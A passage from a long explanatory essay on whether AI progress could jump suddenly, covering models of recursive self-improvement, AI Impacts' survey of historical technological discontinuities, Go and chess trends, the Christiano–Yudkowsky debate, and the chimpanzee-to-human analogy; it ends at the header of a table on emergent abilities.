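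Training and testing a model will always take some time, so Ord has a good argument that the curve will never become vertical, but progress could still be fast. If every generation took six months and squared the previous one's score, a score of 10 would become 100 million after three generations, or a year and a half. In Ord's analysis, such a loop by default grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

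Ord also notes that when S stands for efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not its intelligence. A thousand times as many researchers may not solve a problem that one better researcher could. But AI could work on becoming more intelligent when that offered a better return, so the efficiency model may underestimate what is possible.

### Progress and jumps under diminishing returns

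Moore's law lasted for decades because companies kept raising their research spending, and AI has depended even more on rising inputs. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year becomes almost 100 times as large in five years, and no industry can keep that up for long. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends in Genewein and colleagues' estimate continued, effective compute would still rise about 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three. Progress would slow further if better algorithms turned out to depend on more computing.

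Diminishing returns therefore limit how long AI can improve through spending alone, and they make an explosion impossible if r is below 1 by the time AI can do all the research. Even then, progress could be very fast for a while after AI takes over the research, before gradually slowing. Eth and Davidson guess that the time for software to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months when AI researchers first become available in large numbers.

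An explosion in these models is a smooth acceleration rather than a jump, and Eth and Davidson say explicitly that their analysis doesn't require sudden leaps in capability. But the equations don't rule out leaps either, because they describe the average result of many small improvements. Suppose r is 0.7, the next two doublings would take 12 and 14.8 months, and somebody finds a method that quadruples the quality of the software at once. That is a jump of a little over two years, even though returns are diminishing and no explosion is possible. Growth is then slower than before the jump, unless the method also makes new easy ideas available. The equations give no estimate of how often researchers find such methods.

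## How often other technologies have advanced in jumps

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often somebody finds a method far better than the one before. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched for jumps in technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators. The group wanted a starting estimate for AI, which it could adjust for anything that makes AI unusual.

### How AI Impacts searched

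AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in jumps. Some came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, and others came from searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. The researchers ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the height of the tallest structure and the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance).

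For each new record, a researcher looked at the earlier ones and decided whether a straight line or an exponential fitted them better, and how far back the current trend went. The researcher took the average rate between the first and last points of that period as the past rate, then calculated the size of the jump and judged whether it was robust. Many large jumps were excluded because they were not. Book production, for example, has only one estimate every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily be a century ahead of the trend by chance.

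### Ten large jumps

Ten events produced jumps that were both large (at least 100 years) and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
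| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given mass | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

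Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one jump of this kind. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year. These jumps still accounted for about 14 percent of a typical trend's total progress, because each was equal to at least a century of improvement.

AI Impacts lists many more jumps on the project's main page, with 88 of at least ten years, 39 of them large, from 63 events. Most of them weren't robust. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend by one calculation, but nobody had built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years, so it's hard to say what the trend was. The total also includes an event once for each trend it broke. The ten events in the table produced 14 large, robust jumps, because the Djoser pyramid broke three trends in height, the *Great Eastern* broke two in ship size, and the 1919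 flight set records for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons.

The 32 percent figure is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers were looking for trends with jumps. Grace treats it as an upper limit at best. The ten events are also less varied than they look, because four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Two involved the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, whose *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable.

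### The jump to nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most famous example of a jump, though the size of the jump depends greatly on the curve one expects progress to follow. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. On this measure, the best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

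On an exponential trend, the rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 more doublings:

11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

On a straight line, the past gain is 1.5 in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, so the same step is worth

4,498 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 3 million years

The table's figure of about 7,000 years comes from AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which assumes an exponential trend and uses actual dates and explosives instead of round numbers. All three results are so far above 100 years that the choice of curve doesn't change the conclusion, though it would matter a great deal for a jump of 20 or 30 years.

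Nuclear weapons were an enormous technical jump, but their economic advantage took several years to develop. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920 if one bought TNT, and about $16,800 in 1946 if one built another atomic bomb. Including the cost of developing the bomb raises the second figure to about $111,000. This comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares nuclear weapons with firebombing. It puts the two at a similar cost during the war, even with development included, and makes nuclear weapons about ten times cheaper by 1950.

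The jump in the bomb's power came mainly from nuclear reactions releasing vastly more energy than chemical ones, though people sometimes attribute it to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear reactor is instead about how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. The record of explosives is evidence about how far a new invention can leap ahead, but it is little evidence about whether one AI system would suddenly start to improve itself.

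### What caused the jumps

Some jumps happened when a technology that had been improving gradually crossed a threshold, as aeroplanes did when they became able to fly across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. When aeroplanes did have the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

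Intercontinental missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. No missile could break this record by a small margin. Grace notes that somebody who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump, so a jump on one measure needn't surprise people who track another.

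New physics caused the jumps in explosives and superconductors. From 1957, physicists had a theory that they thought ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a superconductor at around that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics, 26 years ahead of the trend. The large jump came the next year, when a related material passed 90 kelvin. Similarly, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even most physicists didn't think nuclear weapons possible until a few years before their use.

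Sudden spending can also cause jumps. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, probably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Other jumps came from projects that few people had wanted. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Germany used it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

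That fits a broader pattern in the data. The researchers classed 16 of their trends as features of a product, such as the size of a ship, which are useful but aren't the main purpose of the work. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, robust or not, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closest to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, had no large jumps. This is probably because people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about, and find many small ones before anyone finds a big one. However, six trends is a small sample, and classifying the trends took some judgement.

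### Jumps and lasting changes of pace

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those the change came at about the same time as a jump. Twenty trends had a jump of any kind, so at most one of the 18 without a jump had a sharp change in pace. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 1987 discovery. The change was even larger for explosives. The power of the best weapons doubled roughly every 18 months from 1945 to 1960, compared with every 500 years before, and by 1960 they were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT.

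If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate. But Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that somebody should check. Part of it may come from how the group measures jumps. Suppose a score rises by 2 points a year, and researchers record it every ten years. Just after one measurement, the pace increases to 20 points a year. The next measurement shows a gain of 200 points, which is a 90-year jump by the group's formula, although no single year contained a leap.

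A jump isn't always followed by further progress. After the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Some of the most important inventions also didn't produce a clear jump. After the printing press arrived, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but the data don't show a robust jump. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis either, because they were already falling fast.

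### Chess, image recognition and Go

AI Impacts included two AI trends in its survey and found no jump equal to ten or more years' progress in either. It measured progress in chess using ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports steady progress from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump equal to four years' progress in 2008. That jump came when the association switched some programs to faster computers and a much stronger program arrived.

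These ratings leave out machines that need special hardware, such as Deep Blue. Readers complained about a similar omission in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), whose chess graph showed the same steady rise but didn't include AlphaZero.

The other trend was image recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4 percent of its labels wrong, while every other team got at least 25 percent wrong. Its success persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was only three years ahead of the earlier trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years by the reciprocal of the error rate.

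The competition had existed for just two years, so there was hardly a trend to break. A ten-year jump in the raw error rate was also impossible. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year, from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. A ten-year jump would have required eleven years of such progress in one year, a fall of 26.4 points, which is more than the 25.8 points that remained.

Go, which AI Impacts left out of its survey, is a better candidate for a jump. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play in 2017, but the last few years of that climb may have been abrupt. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and the next March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one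 of the strongest earlier programs, had thought this would take another decade.

Much of AlphaGo's gain over earlier Go programs came from greater resources. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, and that its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than its best rival. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend to predict superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule.

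Christiano later made a larger estimate, based on the 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and he estimated the earlier pace at about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He considered subtracting a few years, because the new program used more computing and because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences, but settled on about ten. Yudkowsky had said in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend. So they roughly agree on the size of the lead, which puts Go at the border of a moderate jump. However, DeepMind built up that lead through several versions over about two years, so no single step was that large.

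Go also shows why a survey like this can hardly find a large jump in AI. At 200 Elo points a year, a 100-year jump would take more than 20,000 points, over six times the total gain from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero. A century of progress is small in a slow field, such as explosives before 1945, but in a fast field it may exceed the range of the measure. The absence of 100-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that AI advances smoothly.

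### An independent estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' choice of cases. He took 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and read enough about each to make a judgement. He thought 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called the jump big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent).

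Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of the big jumps as large and robust. That would leave such jumps in 4 of 50 technologies, which he rounded up to 10 percent, compared with 32 percent in AI Impacts' sample. His guess is plausible, since AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. The big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He therefore used a 1 percent chance per year for technologies that do jump, or about 0.1 percent for technologies in general.

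For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30 percent chance that it is a technology that jumps and, if it is, a 2 percent chance of a jump each year. Over twenty years, that comes to about a 10 percent chance of a jump, compared with 2 percent at the general rate. He admitted that he based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster, not on a calculation. Both twenty-year figures are for a jump at any time in the period. A jump at one particular moment, such as just before AI reaches human level, is much less likely unless something about that moment makes jumps more common.

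### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what history shows

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this evidence in long online chats, the first of which MIRI (2021) posted that November. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology. He thought Yudkowsky was predicting something more like nuclear weapons, which Christiano considered the most extreme case in recent history. Even nuclear weapons had taken years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country responsible for about a third of the world's spending on munitions.

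Christiano's explanation was that inventions start out poor. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was useful for travel, and as it improved, more people worked on it and progress became more predictable. He expected big jumps mainly in areas where few people were working, as in Go before DeepMind started on it. AI was already becoming a large industry, so he expected its surprises to get smaller.

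The survey gives this argument some support, since jumps were rarest on the measures closest to a product's purpose. It cannot settle the dispute about the first aeroplane, which Yudkowsky considered as good an example for his side as the bomb. When a measure starts at zero, its first rise counts as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves such cases out. The group argues that these cases seldom matter, because an important new technology usually replaces something slightly worse. Yudkowsky doubted that this would apply to AI. He said that having 95 percent of what it takes to build a self-replicating organism doesn't produce even 10 percent of the effect.

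Yudkowsky also raised his usual objection that measures are chosen in hindsight. Christiano had first measured Go skill in "stones", a unit based on the handicaps that players give each other, and Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked it because it made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph was from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. Yudkowsky complained more generally that nobody in the field had announced a year beforehand that computers were about to beat the best human Go players. That is mostly fair, although Yamashita's forecast came close, and the games researcher Michael Bowling had said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

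Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction about the next few years on which they would disagree, and it took them a long time to find one. They eventually gave different odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Christiano at about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16. The gold-medal score in July 2025 favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, the ratio of their odds. It also doesn't show a jump, because steady progress would have reached the gold-medal threshold too.

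The history of other technologies could never have settled the matter for Yudkowsky, who said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from coal or nuclear weapons. AI Impacts has examined the main reasons for expecting a difference and found none convincing, but it calls the question open. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the speed with which humans left the other apes behind, rather than any technology.

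## The comparison with the evolution of the human mind

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split roughly six or seven million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. Humans have since developed the technology to land on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites. People who expect a jump in AI progress can cite this as a case where minds made a similar jump.

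The argument has three premises: that small biological changes gave our ancestors reflexive consciousness (awareness of one's own thoughts as thoughts), that this awareness greatly increased their abilities, and that AI development resembles evolution closely enough for something similar to happen again. If all three are true, a modest change to an AI system could produce a jump even after years of diminishing returns. Most recent versions of the argument leave out consciousness and refer only to intelligence, which makes them easier to defend.

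### From Teilhard's threshold to chimpanzees

The version with consciousness comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who studied fossils. In *Hominization* (1923), he argued that humans are physically much like other primates but began an entirely new phase of life on Earth. He gave a fuller account in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death. He wrote that humans were set apart by the power "no longer merely to know, but to know that one knows".

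P2P Foundation's *Teilhard de Chardin on the Process of Hominization* reprints the passage in which Teilhard compares the origin of human thought to boiling. In his account, nervous systems had been growing more complex for over 500 million years, like water warming in a kettle, before a little extra heat brought one kind of ape to the boil. Its organs hardly changed, but it crossed the threshold of thought "at a single stride". His later essay, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, describes a feedback loop, a "chain-reaction" in which conscious beings deliberately increase the complexity that made them conscious, and so become more conscious still.

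The biologist Peter Medawar, in a review also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, called most of the book nonsense. He objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy" as metaphors but treated them as if they kept their scientific meaning, and that no evidence supports a main track of evolution leading to consciousness. The boiling comparison also treats a metaphor as science, because nobody has ever measured a "psychical temperature" the way anyone can measure the temperature of water. Teilhard conceded that scientists can say nothing about the crossing. His threshold illustrates how steady growth could end in a jump, but it isn't evidence that one occurred.

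I. J. Good's version of the comparison does not require a threshold. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would probably cost many times as much, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, which would start an intelligence explosion.

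Good considered the possibility that brains have a maximum size. He wrote in a note that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as some companies do when they grow too large. But he thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer, such as the difficulty of balancing a bigger head.

Good's estimate is flawed because years of evolution are a poor measure of engineering difficulty. Much of that time went into the chemistry of cells, which a computer doesn't need.

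The later argument, about the evolution from chimpanzees to humans, is mainly Yudkowsky's. He emphasises that evolution kept producing large improvements in hominids, with no sign that each took ten times as long as the last. By his dates, *Homo erectus* appeared 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that. He admits that these markers are arbitrary and that nobody can say exactly how much cleverer each species was.

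His more precise argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. Better ways of thinking must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, at least for much of the time that brains were growing.

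Yudkowsky also asks why only one species has come to dominate by intelligence. Vast numbers of species are poisonous, but none has poison so superior that it has taken over. If each mental improvement had been much harder than the one before, other apes should have had time to nearly catch up. These are reasonable arguments against steeply diminishing returns, but they don't show that there was a jump, because returns could have been steady.

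### Brains that grew by degrees

The biological changes look small. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into an even liquid and counts the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain that size. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, compared with perhaps 6 or 7 billion in a chimpanzee's.

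People have about two and a half times as many neurons in the cortex as chimpanzees, which seems too small a difference to explain achievements like the moon landing. Neuron counts are also a poor guide to ability across species. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number.

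Fossils show no sudden step either. In 2024, Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed skulls from seven million years of human evolution. They found that brains grew mostly by gradual increases within each species, rather than in leaps between species.

Yudkowsky explains why a complicated new brain part would have been surprising. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, that is

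2 × ln(500,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25. A mutation that helps only in combination with another one can't spread until the other is common. Complex machinery therefore takes a long sequence of such steps, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate people from their common ancestor with chimpanzees.

Another argument is that brain size itself produced the human advantage, so AI might leap ahead when given more hardware. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI approached human level. A jump would require the opportunity to gain from extra hardware to appear suddenly. Yudkowsky also gives size little weight, because natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved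 sooner.

### What other animals know about their own minds

A small physical change could still have produced a mind of a different kind. Charles Darwin disagreed, writing in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed his view in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that brains had evolved gradually, but argued that only people can reason about relations between relations, regardless of what the related things look like.

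In one test of this ability, an animal sees two identical shapes and must then choose another pair of identical shapes over a pair of different ones. None of the shapes in either new pair matches the original shapes. Pigeons and baboons can learn similar tasks with displays of 16 pictures, but they do worse with fewer pictures. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli concluded that the animals were responding to how varied a display looked, without any idea of sameness.

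In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could match pairs of items by whether the items within each pair were the same or different. The crows had practised only matching single items that were alike, and they solved the new task without further training. This makes an absolute gap between humans and other animals less plausible, though matching pairs of shapes is still very far from algebra.

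Reflexive consciousness is harder to test, because animals can't describe their thoughts. Psychologists instead study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own memory or certainty. Robert Hampton (2001) showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining the test earned a pellet they liked less. On some trials, they had to take the test. The monkeys did better when they had chosen to take it, and when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture, they usually declined.

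Sceptics reply that an animal can learn such behaviour without thinking about its own mind. In a 1995 experiment by David Smith and colleagues, a dolphin had to tell a high tone from lower ones and could press a third paddle to skip a trial. It skipped mostly when the tones were close in pitch, but it could have learned that those tones often went unrewarded. This explanation works less well for Hampton's monkeys, who chose whether to take the test before they saw it. Even so, a monkey may respond to a weak memory without thinking "I have forgotten".

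Animals probably have some components of reflexive consciousness and lack others. That is evidence against Teilhard's single stride, since the components could have evolved at different times. It also means that monitoring one's own memory isn't enough to produce technology.

Having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, is different from monitoring one's own thinking. In the 2024 *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, scientists and philosophers wrote that there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. If they are right, experience is too common to explain why only humans went to the Moon. A machine might also check its own reasoning without experiencing anything. The comparison with AI therefore depends on what self-monitoring lets a system do, whether or not the system has experiences.

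### A human revolution, or a slow build-up

The archaeologist Richard Klein has long defended a sudden change, the closest idea in archaeology to Teilhard's threshold. Skeletons much like ours are far older than 50,000 years, but Klein argued that fully modern behaviour, including art and elaborate tools, appeared only around then. He suspected that the cause was a genetic mutation that affected the brain and perhaps made modern language possible.

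Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that archaeologists had relied too much on Europe. Modern humans brought their skills to Europe from elsewhere, so the change there looks abrupt. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found that the same skills appeared one by one over a much longer period. Later finds have mostly supported their account.

| Find | Age in years |
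|---|---|
| Two logs joined by a notch, Kalambo Falls, Zambia | At least 476,000 |
| Signs of deliberate fire-making, Barnham, England | About 400,000 |
| Pigments and stone from distant sources, Olorgesailie, Kenya | About 300,000 |
| Shell beads, Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | At least 142,000 |
| Crosshatched drawing, Blombos Cave, South Africa | About 73,000 |
| Painting of a pig with humanlike figures, Sulawesi, Indonesia | At least 51,200 |

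The oldest two probably predate *Homo sapiens*. Klein's supporters can reply that early examples are scattered and such objects become common only later. But some human populations began to separate well over 100,000 years before his proposed mutation, and people everywhere have the same capacity for language and art. The much simpler explanation is that the capacity is older than the separation.

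The build-up was also uneven. *The Revolution That Still Isn't*, by Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will (2023), describes skills that appeared at different times in different regions and sometimes disappeared again. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the gain in what people could do therefore came long after their brains had reached roughly their present size.

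### Self-awareness, language and accumulated culture

If brains changed little while human abilities grew enormously, something other than brains must account for much of the gain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the gain came from culture, which lets each generation add to what earlier ones learned. He argues that individual people are not clever enough to invent most of what they need to survive.

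One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers found the plant and made their own flour, but skipped some of the preparation, and both died. They were presumably as self-aware as the Yandruwandha, and lacked only the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo.

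Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested the same idea by giving a set of puzzles to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden food. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution, they succeeded about 74 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as the apes. Small children seem to have a special advantage in learning from others.

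Self-awareness is still relevant. A teacher who notices what a pupil doesn't know will teach better, and language helps with almost everything people learn from each other. These abilities evolved together and depend on each other, so nobody has been able to isolate the contribution of reflexive consciousness, which is the weakest part of Teilhard's version of the argument.

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that culture explains the human advantage, and that the advantage was a one-time gain from crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate. AI systems couldn't repeat that gain, because they already learn from what people have written. He replies that people may be only slightly past the threshold. They pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of others. But he grants that the first 1 percent of the ability to share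 knowledge might have added more than the remaining 99 percent would.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is more doubtful that anything similar could happen in AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in ability. The animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slight changes in their genes carry over. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that individual brains improved smoothly, and that the jump came when culture started to preserve what they learned. He doubts that AI research has a comparable untapped reserve, roughly a billion times what it now uses.

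Pope gives a good reason not to expect the same mechanism in AI, though AI could have a different one. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how one invention can make others possible. Farming produced surpluses and cities, which supported full-time specialists and the first writing. Such a cascade can look like a break in the historical record even if the pressure behind it never changed.

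After the human mind evolved, knowledge began to accumulate faster and kept doing so, which was mostly a trend break. A participant in *Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list debate, made the same objection to predictions of godlike AI within weeks. He wrote that human history mainly shows sharp changes in growth rates, not in levels. His opponent gave up the comparison and replied that a self-improving AI would follow a different equation, because its rate of progress would depend on its own current ability.

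### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known objection to the chimpanzee argument comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at science and technology because evolution was hardly selecting for those abilities. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at building on each other's knowledge, but would have done little to increase their number of offspring. A teacher in particular gains little from teaching, even if the group gains a great deal. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they would find such changes early and adopt them one at a time, and usefulness would grow much more smoothly.

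AI Impacts adds that humans may not have been far ahead of earlier hominids at surviving and reproducing, which is what evolution selected for. If evolution had instead selected for what humans are good at, it would probably have produced animals that had chimpanzee-sized brains and were humanlike but somewhat worse at everything.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on that essay followed by a debate, Yudkowsky answers that a different target doesn't guarantee smooth progress. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the impact. Evolution can add only a few genes at a time, yet people who evolved to chip flint and outwit each other could also learn metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that some small addition to an ape's brain must generalise very widely, and that AI researchers might come across something similar.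 He calls the opposing view an argument from ignorance because it assumes progress is smooth wherever nobody knows the shape of the curve.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo tries to settle the matter by asking why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45 percent chance that culture would have been useful to them but evolution selected for it poorly, which is the explanation that best fits Christiano's case. He gives a 40 percent chance that culture isn't much use until a species is good enough at other things, and a 15 percent chance that it requires complicated adaptations.

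The 40 percent case would favour Yudkowsky, and simple arithmetic shows why. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to the first failure is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

That is 10 attempts if p is 90 percent, 20 if it is 95 percent and 100 if it is 99 percent. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture much more valuable. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty. Animals might be able to copy fishing long before they can copy house-building, so the total number of skills could still grow gradually.

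Another commenter, Rohin Shah, defended Christiano with the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student learns it unusually fast because they already know a lot of mathematics from physics. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the student had never been trying to learn algebra before.

Christiano's contrast holds for language models, but less strongly than it first appears. Pretraining selects for predicting text, and abilities such as translation emerge as by-products, much as the ability to do physics did in humans. Developers also test for useful abilities and train for them after pretraining, so they should notice many gains while these are still small. However, Ngo gives only a 30 percent chance that they will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. If they overlook one for years while their computers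 get faster, it could bring a large gain when somebody tries it. Laboratory experiments also show that networks can learn some skills abruptly, even though training changes their weights gradually.

### From one case to a probability

The human example shows that a brain not very different from a chimpanzee's can support far greater abilities, at least in a species that shares its knowledge. Such a leap is therefore possible, but it is much harder to say how likely one is in AI, because there is only one case. The astronomer Robert Jastrow inferred from the history of life that humans would have a more intelligent successor. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that "metaphor and analogy are not logical implication".

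The one case is also a biased sample, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to ask the question. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this effect in 2012, and Yudkowsky explains it with an example about lockpickers. Each lockpicker has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. For the few who open all five by luck, the successes tend to be spread fairly evenly over the five hours, even if one lock is ten times as hard as another.

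By the same reasoning, any extremely unlikely steps towards human intelligence should be spread across the billions of years of life on Earth. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to plausibly include one, so this last stretch probably didn't depend on extreme luck. That supports the analogy, but it doesn't show how hard the same stretch will be for engineers. People easily make freely rotating wheels, for example, which evolution has hardly ever produced.

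Christiano adds that the plausibility of his explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence has no special tendency to jump, and let q be the probability that evolution's different target would produce a leap like ours anyway. If intelligence does have that tendency, the probability of the leap is at most 1, so seeing the leap can multiply the odds of the tendency by at most 1/q. Someone who initially gives the tendency a 10 percent probability should end up no higher than about 18 percent if q is one half, or about 53 percent if q is one tenth.

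## Experiments on sudden changes in trained models

Human intelligence evolved only once, but researchers can train the same kind of neural network hundreds of times and examine it at every stage of training. They have seen many skills appear suddenly, although some of the jumps came from how they scored the tests.

### Emergent abilities

An emergent ability is a skill that, by a given measure, is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples from published tests. The table lists the smallest model that showed each ability and the number of arithmetic operations used to train that model.

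| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
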